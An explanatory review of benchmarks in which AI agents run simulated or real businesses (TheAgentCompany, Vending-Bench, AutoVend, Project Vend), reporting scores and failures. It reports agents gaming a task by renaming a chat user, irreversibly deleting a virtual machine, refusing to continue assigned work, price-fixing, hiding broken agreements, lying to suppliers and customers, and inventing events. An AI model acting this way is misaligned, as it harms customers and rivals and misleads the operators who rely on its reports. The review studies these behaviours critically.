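The top two models ran on a newer release of OpenHands than the others, which may account for some of their lead.

The formula implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 48 per cent of the available points on average, but only about a quarter of them on the tasks it failed. So most of its failures were not near misses, at least by the benchmark's own marking.

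Gemini 2.0 Flash took the most steps because it sometimes got stuck in loops or explored aimlessly. It was still cheap, at about $5 per completed task compared with about $14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Flash could not do many of the tasks however much was spent. GPT-4o took the fewest steps, apparently because it was better at giving up on tasks beyond its ability.

Xu and colleagues also tried OWL-RolePlay, a system of several agents, using GPT-4o and o3-mini. It completed 4.0 per cent of the tasks, less than half the share that GPT-4o completed alone in OpenHands. The main agent handed web tasks to a browsing agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent tried again with a new plan, the browsing agent often failed to resume where it had stopped. OWL-RolePlay and OpenHands also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents.

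### Which kinds of work were hard

| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 39.3% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 37.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Human resources | 29 | 34.5% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
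| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Xu and colleagues point out that agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks, which they think most people would find easier. They attribute this to developers having trained and tested models heavily on code, much of which is public, while companies keep their paperwork private.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results in the table. The best models did about as well at project management and human resources, which are also office work, as they did at engineering. Models did badly at data science, which involves code. The smaller categories also have too few tasks to support strong conclusions. In finance, a single task changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

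The results for each website suggest another explanation, that a model can understand tax and still do badly at finance because it can't use an online office suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41.2 per cent of the tasks that needed Plane and 33.8 per cent of those that needed GitLab, but only 12.9 per cent of those that needed ownCloud, where the spreadsheets and documents were. None of the 13 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested scored higher on ownCloud.

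The paper also takes low scores on tasks that use RocketChat as a sign that models lack communication skills. There is less evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29.1 per cent of the chat tasks, only slightly below its overall rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on them than overall. GPT-4o completed 5.1 per cent of them, compared with 8.6 per cent overall, so the claim may hold for some weaker models.

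### How the agents failed

Xu and colleagues describe several failures in detail but do not count how often each kind occurred.

Websites caused much of the trouble. A welcome message in ownCloud covered the page, and the OpenHands agent, which read pages as text, could not find the "x" to close it. OWL-RolePlay, which used images of the page, handled the pop-up better but clicked on the wrong things more often. A person would barely notice the pop-up, but it can stop an agent at the first step of a task that requires documents stored on the site.

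Agents also missed what colleagues implied. In one task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, describing her as a member of the frontend team and "a great person to connect with". (The staff list has her as the human resources manager, so Alex seems to have got her job wrong.) The agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished, apparently because it took getting an answer as the goal.

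Another agent had to write its responses to a file called "answer.docx", which most office workers would recognise as a Word document. The agent wrote plain text into a file with that name, and the task failed.

In the oddest case, an agent could not find the person it needed to question on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to match. The renamed user was no more likely to know the answer. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself" and describe it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. The agent met the sub-goal of finding a user with the right name, but in a way that didn't serve the purpose of the task. An employee who couldn't find a colleague would normally ask someone else or report the problem. In a real office, the damage would also outlast the task, because messages for either person might go to the wrong one.

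### TheMCPCompany: the same tasks with better tools

If websites were the main obstacle, replacing them should improve the scores. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TheMCPCompany* by adapting all 175 tasks to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer tools to a language model, and running six models from 2025. With an MCP tool, an agent can approve a code change directly instead of having to find the right page and button in a browser.

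The researchers created more than 18,000 tools, far too many to describe in a context window, so they gave the agent a search function. The agent describes what it needs to the function, which returns the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning. In a separate test, they gave the agent only the small set of tools that each task required.

| Model | Completed with browser | Completed with tool search | Completed with the right tools supplied | Cost with browser | Cost with tool search |
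|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% | $2.20 | $0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% | $5.02 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% | $14.58 | $7.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% | $0.41 | $0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% | $1.72 | $0.75 |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% | $1.17 | $0.83 |

With a browser, o3 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but with the relevant tools it completed about two fifths. Much of its apparent inability to do office work was therefore difficulty operating websites. The comparison calls for some caution because supplying only the relevant tools also gives the agent a hint about the solution, and the researchers had to edit the task descriptions and marking scripts to suit the new tools.

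More than half of the tasks still failed in every test. To see why, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when it received the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these cases, it found the correct tools but neglected part of the instructions, such as by deleting only some of the code repositories when told to delete them all. In another third, it settled for a tool that looked relevant. When asked to send a private message, for example, it first found a tool for posting in a channel, so it posted there and tagged the person.

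The researchers also added 17 tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. Ten were single actions, such as deleting a resource, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine. The other seven gave a broader goal, such as repairing a broken app, and no model completed more than one. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking, and often did not test whether their repair had worked. GPT-5 irreversibly deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the difference in completion rates is large, and the broader goals are closer to what an owner would ask of a manager.

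### Newer scores

Few later results seem to exist. According to OpenTrain, a website that tracks research code, the benchmark's official repository of results had not changed between November 2025 and mid-2026. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper, a site that collects model scores, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from 2025, first with 52.4 per cent. The site doesn't show the run behind the score, so this is weak evidence of a record.

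*BizAgentBench* (2026) gives a better idea of how current models perform. It counts a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and meets a set of protection requirements. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's figure fell to 40.0 per cent when the researchers measured reliability over three runs. This drop suggests that a current agent can complete a business task once and fail it on another attempt, which a single completion rate would not show. The tasks differ from those in TheAgentCompany, so the percentages don't show how far agents have advanced since that benchmark.

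### An employee's work, already assigned

In every TheAgentCompany task, someone has already decided what needs doing. The tax task, for example, specifies the form, the files and the person to consult. The agent has to work out the steps, but it doesn't have to decide whether to claim the credit or whether to spend its time on something else. The benchmark therefore tests an employee's duties, and even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent could run the firm.

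Xu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their tasks are fairly straightforward because a program has to be able to grade them, and they leave out creative work such as thinking of new products. They suggest that later benchmarks include vaguer instructions and longer projects, such as taking a product from idea to completion. They also tested only two scaffolds and did not measure human performance. People completed every task to check that it was possible, but recruiting enough qualified workers for a proper comparison would have cost too much because one task can take several hours.

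Milsom's thesis gives some idea of how much it helps an agent to have a task spelled out. It includes 12 new wealth-management tasks, each with a short brief and a detailed one, for an agent running GPT-4o. In one, the agent compares the beneficiaries of a trust in a client database with those in the legal deed. The short brief names the sources and the output file. The detailed brief also lists the steps in order, including where to look first, and includes an instruction to upload the result. With detailed briefs, the agent generally passed more checkpoints and completed more tasks, with modest changes in cost. This is one model on a small set of tasks, but the result is to be expected, since the person writing a detailed brief has already done part of the agent's work.

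In a real company, a manager often writes the brief. TheAgentCompany's internal documents include quarterly goals for each department, such as making database queries faster and attending trade shows, but the researchers wrote these as background. As in ChatDev and MetaGPT, the company has no money or customers to lose, so no one has to choose between the goals.

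## Simulated shops: Vending-Bench and its successors

Unlike TheAgentCompany, Vending-Bench gives an agent customers to satisfy and money it can lose. Backlund and Petersson released it in February 2025. A single agent runs one simulated vending machine and decides what to stock, where to buy it and how much to charge. Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025, and other researchers have since built larger simulated shops. The early agents mostly failed because they lost track of the business. The best current ones keep operating for a simulated year, so attention has shifted to how they make money.

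### How the first version works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. GPT-4o writes their replies, which arrive the next day. To place an order, the agent must send a list of products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive.

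A second agent, standing in for a human worker or a robot, then carries the goods to the machine. It can also collect the cash, set the prices and count the stock. The main agent sends it instructions in ordinary English and can ask afterwards what it did. The main agent also has the scratchpad and the other memory tools described earlier.

Most tools move the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. Another tool skips to the next morning, when the agent receives a list of what customers bought.

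The simulator calculates those sales once a day. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, the number of items that would normally sell at that price, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. In outline:

**Daily sales = normal sales × price effect × calendar and weather × variety effect, plus or minus random noise**

Suppose a machine normally sells ten cans of cola a day at a reference price of $2, and each 1 per cent increase above that price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent. An agent that charges 20 per cent more, $2.40, sells about 30 per cent fewer cans, which is seven a day. Sales are higher on a sunny weekend in June than on a rainy Monday in February. A good range of products also raises sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half. The agent has to infer these effects from its sales.

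When the run ends, Backlund and Petersson add up the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock, valued at its wholesale price. This net worth is the main score.

### Good averages and bad runs

Each model had five runs. The models are old now, and the scores matter mainly as history.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
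| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Each model started with $500. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average final net worth was less than $100 above that, and GPT-4o's was below it. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in one run it sold nothing.

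Sonnet's best run also looks better in net worth than in cash. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than $500 in cash, and it was a different run. The agent in Sonnet's best run kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage, so much of its net worth was unsold stock. The benchmark values that stock at what the agent paid for it, which overstates its value if it never sells.

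The human result is also hard to compare because the person covered only 67 simulated days in the five hours allowed, while o3-mini ran for as many as 222, so the person had less time to earn money. They negotiated prices and tried a wide range of products but, unlike Sonnet, did not notice that sales were better on certain days. They thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, which is plausible but is one person's opinion of their own ability.

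### The shop that its agent declared closed

Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began to go wrong when the agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of the expected arrival date in the supplier's confirmation. It told the second agent to stock the machine. Deliveries could arrive later in the day, and the goods were not yet in the storeroom, so the second agent reported errors.

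The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours, but it searched for emergency contacts and emailed an "Executive Team" that did not exist. It had also misread the rule for ending a run, which was ten days of unpaid fees, as ten days without sales. Believing that it was close to failure, it sent out a notice that the business was closing.

The simulator had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent complained about unauthorised charges, then wrote to the FBI's internet crime centre to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever it stopped using tools, the software sent a standard message telling it to continue its mission. The agent refused, saying that the business was dead and only the police could deal with it. Its later replies imitated entries in a crime database, and one called the business "metaphysically impossible".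 The agent counted $24 in stolen money, equal to 12 daily fees.

The $476 left in the account matches Sonnet's worst score in the table. Backlund and Petersson rank that score second when comparing each participant's worst run, behind only the human's single attempt. Simulated time advances when the agent uses tools, so an agent that gives up in the third week apparently stops paying fees too. An agent that keeps trying but buys badly can end up with less money. Net worth is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent has lost control of the business.

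Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. It demanded as much as $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. o3-mini began typing the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, then began narrating its situation as a story in which the main character checked an old email and noticed the date. Gemini then restocked the machine and made some sales.

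A single confusing detail in the simulator set off many of these failures, so the benchmark may exaggerate how often agents would collapse elsewhere. The agents' reactions are harder to excuse, because unexpected errors are a normal part of running a shop and most of these agents never went back to check whether the goods had arrived.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context window could explain the collapses. For each of nine models, they compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled and o3-mini's 34 days after, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before its window would have filled. The correlation between the two dates was weak, at 0.167.

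"Vending-Bench" tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. The paper concludes that growing input alone cannot explain why performance declines.

The results are good evidence against that explanation, although nine averages are a small sample. They are weaker evidence against forgetting. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that fails 51 days later may have lost something it needed. Notes should prevent this, but Sonnet never reread the long summaries it wrote in its scratchpad every day.

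A later result suggests that memory can matter. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made more money when it reasoned less before each action. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled the context window sooner, so the software summarised the history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. It hasn't shown this directly, and Claude Fable 5, which it tested two weeks later, did about equally well at every setting.

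### A year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and the daily fee but scores agents on their bank balance after a simulated year, so unsold stock no longer counts. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent uses its own tools to move stock to the machine and has better tools for notes and reminders.

The suppliers are much harder to deal with. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines, which by then included the shop in Anthropic's office. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and try to deliver another. Even honest suppliers expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

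An agent that stays coherent can now still fail by being too trusting. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, which leaves little room for profit. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

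Andon Labs reports that the best agents use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or looking for another supplier. In the first Vending-Bench, every model in the main comparison used its tools less as time went on. Staying coherent over a year of running a shop is no longer the main obstacle for the best agents, at least in this simulation.

### How much money is there to make?

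Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which it rounds to about $63,000 in a year. The other 63 days are presumably for finding suppliers and learning what sells. The exact total is $62,212, or $62,712 with the starting $500.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach. But people who know how the simulator works calculated that figure, and a person starting with no information might fall well short of it. It is more useful as a rough indication of how much models could still improve than as a measure of human performance.

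The results below come from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except for the older Gemini 3 Pro score, which Inc. reported. Scores are averaged over five runs per model according to the leaderboard, but six according to the September post.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
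| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra averages about $41 a day over the year, a fifth of the daily rate in the estimate. Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives Opus 5's score a margin of about $2,100 either way.

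Progress has still been fast. Andon Labs fits a line through the record scores that rises by $822 a month. At that rate, a model would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, although there is no particular reason to expect the trend to stay linear.

The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees leaves Astra only about $380 ahead.

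### Agents in competition

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and cooperate, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent that undercuts its rivals takes most of their sales. All of the agents would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, which competition law forbids real firms to do.

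In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate prices. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent congratulated itself on the result. Futurism also reports that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that were badly short of stock. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., also lists lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one case, the agent offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered.

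Opus 4.8, a later Claude model, still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deceptions. In one game it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after agreeing to a deal, and warned a rival that a price war would ruin the rival first. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also wrote to its rivals about six times as often, which may explain part of the difference.

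In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete in a vending simulation. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all games, Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). After breaking one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't disclose it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost sales to both rivals.

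TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, adds that Opus 5 began wholesaling without being told to. It offered rivals bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail prices, which let it control their prices without having to trust them to keep a promise.

Opus 5 scored $11,182 when running a machine alone, but TechRepublic and Vending Times both mistakenly give that figure as its average in this contest. TechRepublic also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won.

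### Does bad behaviour pay?

Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and came first. If both figures cover all six games, Opus 5 saved a little over $100 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol by ignoring complaints. Agents in these simulations tend to finish with thousands of dollars, so the refunds are very unlikely to have decided who won.

Similarly, on the solo leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, is second. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but made much less money, though overpriced drinks and fraudulent suppliers explain a good deal of that. Comparing models can't show how much money a particular lie made, because the models differ in many other ways.

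Some individual lies saved the agent money. In one run, a supplier refused Opus 5.5's request for a discount. The agent then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier matched them. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, so this trick may work better in the simulation than in real trade.

In the September tests, none of the three new models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. However, all three new models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

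Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window when the agent wrote the email, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. But Andon Labs chose which excerpts to publish, and few of these counts come from more than a dozen runs.

### "Whatever it takes"

One objection is that the agents were following instructions. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that their prompt included the instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Under the same prompt, only the year-end balance counts. A person given those instructions for a board game would probably bluff, and nobody would think less of them for it.

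The July contest also had an address for reporting problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and management never intervened. An agent could reasonably conclude that nobody minded. Opus 4.8 reasoned similarly when it noted that the simulation let agents message competitors and had no rule against coordinating prices.

The instruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because models with the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score without lying. Some agents also recognised that a tactic was questionable before pursuing it. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

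A fairer test would run the same models with and without the sentence, and perhaps with a line forbidding false statements. TechRepublic cites a different benchmark, on how AI managers treat other agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A line forbidding false statements would probably have a similar effect here. If so, the practical lesson for an owner is to write down what the agent may not do, because some models won't follow limits that aren't stated.

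### Do the agents know it is a simulation?

The agent that wrote to the FBI in 2025 gave no sign of doubting that its business was real, but newer models often show such doubt. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models have gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

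Models' awareness that they are in a simulation makes the findings on conduct harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that thinks this way might treat real customers better. But the same awareness can also improve behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, a reason that would not stop it from colluding where it expected no penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

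Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubts that a model's awareness of being in a simulation makes the results harmless. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A model could mistake either one for the other. It might treat a real customer as a simulated one, and the customer would lose money.

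TechFeed also points out that days before the July results, Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic measured deception in its own audits, and a model that deceives little on average across many situations can still lie often in a competitive game about money.

### AutoVend: twenty machines and a simple rule

Most of the evidence so far comes from one company's simulators. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a separate simulator, built mainly at the Chinese AI company StepFun. One agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days across factories, offices, shopping areas, housing and campuses. It starts with 40,000 Chinese yuan, empty machines and a catalogue of 1,372 products.

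The main difficulty is logistics. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs a flat 35 yuan. The warehouse charges rent on every item. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired product brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Like the first Vending-Bench, AutoVend counts unsold stock at cost in the final score, but only if it has not expired.

The researchers based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. In their model, every product on a shelf has an attraction, which depends on its popularity, its price, the weather and how well stocked it is. The expected number of purchases at a machine, before random variation, is:

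**Expected purchases = U × W ÷ (U + W)**

W is the total attraction of the shelf, and U is the weight given to buying nothing. If W equals U, the formula gives half of U. Doubling W raises sales by only a third, to two thirds of U. Filling every machine to the top therefore has diminishing returns, while the cost of visits keeps growing.

Shi and colleagues checked the model against real sales from a later period. It matched total volume to within 0.7 per cent and predicted weekly sales better than repeating the previous month's average. They assumed, without checking, how customers respond to prices, so the results on pricing deserve less trust.

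They also wrote a program without a language model. It uses a standard inventory rule that balances the profit lost when stock runs out against the cost of having too much. For example, if running one snack short loses 4 yuan of profit and having one too many costs 1 yuan, the program holds enough to meet demand about 80 per cent of the time, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) is 0.8. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly and adjusts prices through small trials.

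| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Rule-based program | 211.0 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 42% | 0.60% |

Every agent made a profit in all three of its runs, but four of the five did worse than the program. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat it every time, by 47 per cent on average. The people who wrote the program also built the simulator, which gave them an advantage, although the program uses only information the agents could see. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or the larger Claude models.

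Spending more was often the profitable choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of site-days, often while the right products were in the warehouse. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked but wasted money on visits. It once sent someone to add four items to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

None of the agents collapsed as in the early Vending-Bench runs. Their mistakes were smaller and more persistent. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units to each of four sites when only three were left, and corrected the order after the system rejected it. Five days later it made the same four requests again. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly late in the run than near the start. This gives little sign that experience was helping, though it doesn't prove that the agents failed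 to learn, because stock levels and the season had changed by then.

Accounting for the cost of running the models changes the ranking here too. GPT-6.1 Sol's assets grew 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its fees were about 80 times as high. The paper's efficiency figures imply fees of roughly $240 a run for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek.

### Online shops: MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench

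Two other benchmarks from 2026 test agents on online retail. Shi and colleagues describe MerchantBench as a test in which an agent runs one online shop and gets feedback on its decisions after delays of different lengths. For example, the effect of a price change might appear quickly, while the effect of a bad stock order might appear weeks later. E-Commerce Bench gives an agent up to four online shops that share their stock. The agent pays to fulfil each order before it receives the money from the sale, so it can run short of cash even when it is profitable.

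Both use real commercial data, whereas Vending-Bench used demand figures generated by GPT-4o. Neither needs anyone to carry goods to a machine, a task that badly hurt the results of several AutoVend agents. MerchantBench isn't a fully independent check on AutoVend, because Qiming Shi is the first author of both papers.

AutoVend's agents buy from a catalogue at set prices and have no rival agents to email, so they cannot lie to suppliers about competing quotes or fix prices with rivals. Its results can therefore serve as an independent check on Andon Labs' findings about business skill, but not on those about conduct.

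## Real shops in offices: Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened Project Vend, an agent-run shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike customers in the simulated shops, who buy according to a formula, these customers could talk to the agent, and they persuaded it to make many bad deals. The shop lost money in its first months but was making steady weekly profits by the end of the year. Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents over that period, so it is hard to show why the shop improved.

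### How the first shop worked

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) reports that an employee brought the fridge from home and that it had no lock, so customers paid by phone and helped themselves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Inc.'s *that time ai ran a passive income small business*. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude.

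Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web but not buy anything. Andon Labs' staff placed the orders, filled the fridge for an hourly fee and answered the agent's questions for free.

Having a person place each order was also a safeguard. Vedomosti reports that the agent tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States.

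Taking requests over Slack made Claudius something like a personal shopper. Andon Labs' founders had expected the agent to choose snacks by following trends, but most of the interest came from people ordering strange specialty items, according to The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), which summarizes the founders' June 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space. A helpful chatbot is well suited to most of a personal shopper's job, but not to refusing discounts.

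### A month of losses

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two that sold Dutch products. It also took up a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders, and it refused requests for dangerous goods. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, an article for *The New Yorker*, that the agent politely turned down employees' requests for methamphetamine and broadswords.

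Its pricing was much worse. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent could have made up to $85 before delivery and labour, but it only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

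The largest losses came from tungsten cubes, which are surprisingly heavy for their size. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others then wanted their own. Claudius quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports that these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent in one day in April. Vedomosti partly blames the developers, because the agent had no inventory system to look up what an item had cost. That criticism is fair, although Claudius could have written the cost in its notes or asked Andon Labs.

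According to Anthropic, Claudius also told customers for a time to send money to an account it had made up on Venmo, a phone payment service. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that the agent itself paid money into the invented account. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, since the company ran the shop and never gave the agent a way to make payments.

Customers soon learned to ask for discounts. Claudius handed out discount codes on Slack, let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic group that ran the project, told CBS News that one of his staff got $200 from the agent by claiming that it had already promised a discount.

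One employee asked why the shop offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. The discount cut prices for nearly every customer, and any item marked up by less than a third would sell at a loss. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. This tendency, called sycophancy, would explain why Claudius agreed with the employee who criticised the discounts and then agreed to the next customer's request for one. Memory probably played a part too, since Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase.

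Anthropic charted the shop's falling net worth but gave no total loss in dollars. It concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but argued that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Its reasons were that better prompts and tools could fix many of the failures, and that an agent needs only to match human performance at a lower cost. The second phase tested part of this claim.

### Two days as a person

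On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee said so, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Lewis-Kraus reports that it had also complained about an employee's tone and claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office. Backlund replied that there wasn't one. During the exchange, Claudius said that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

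The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

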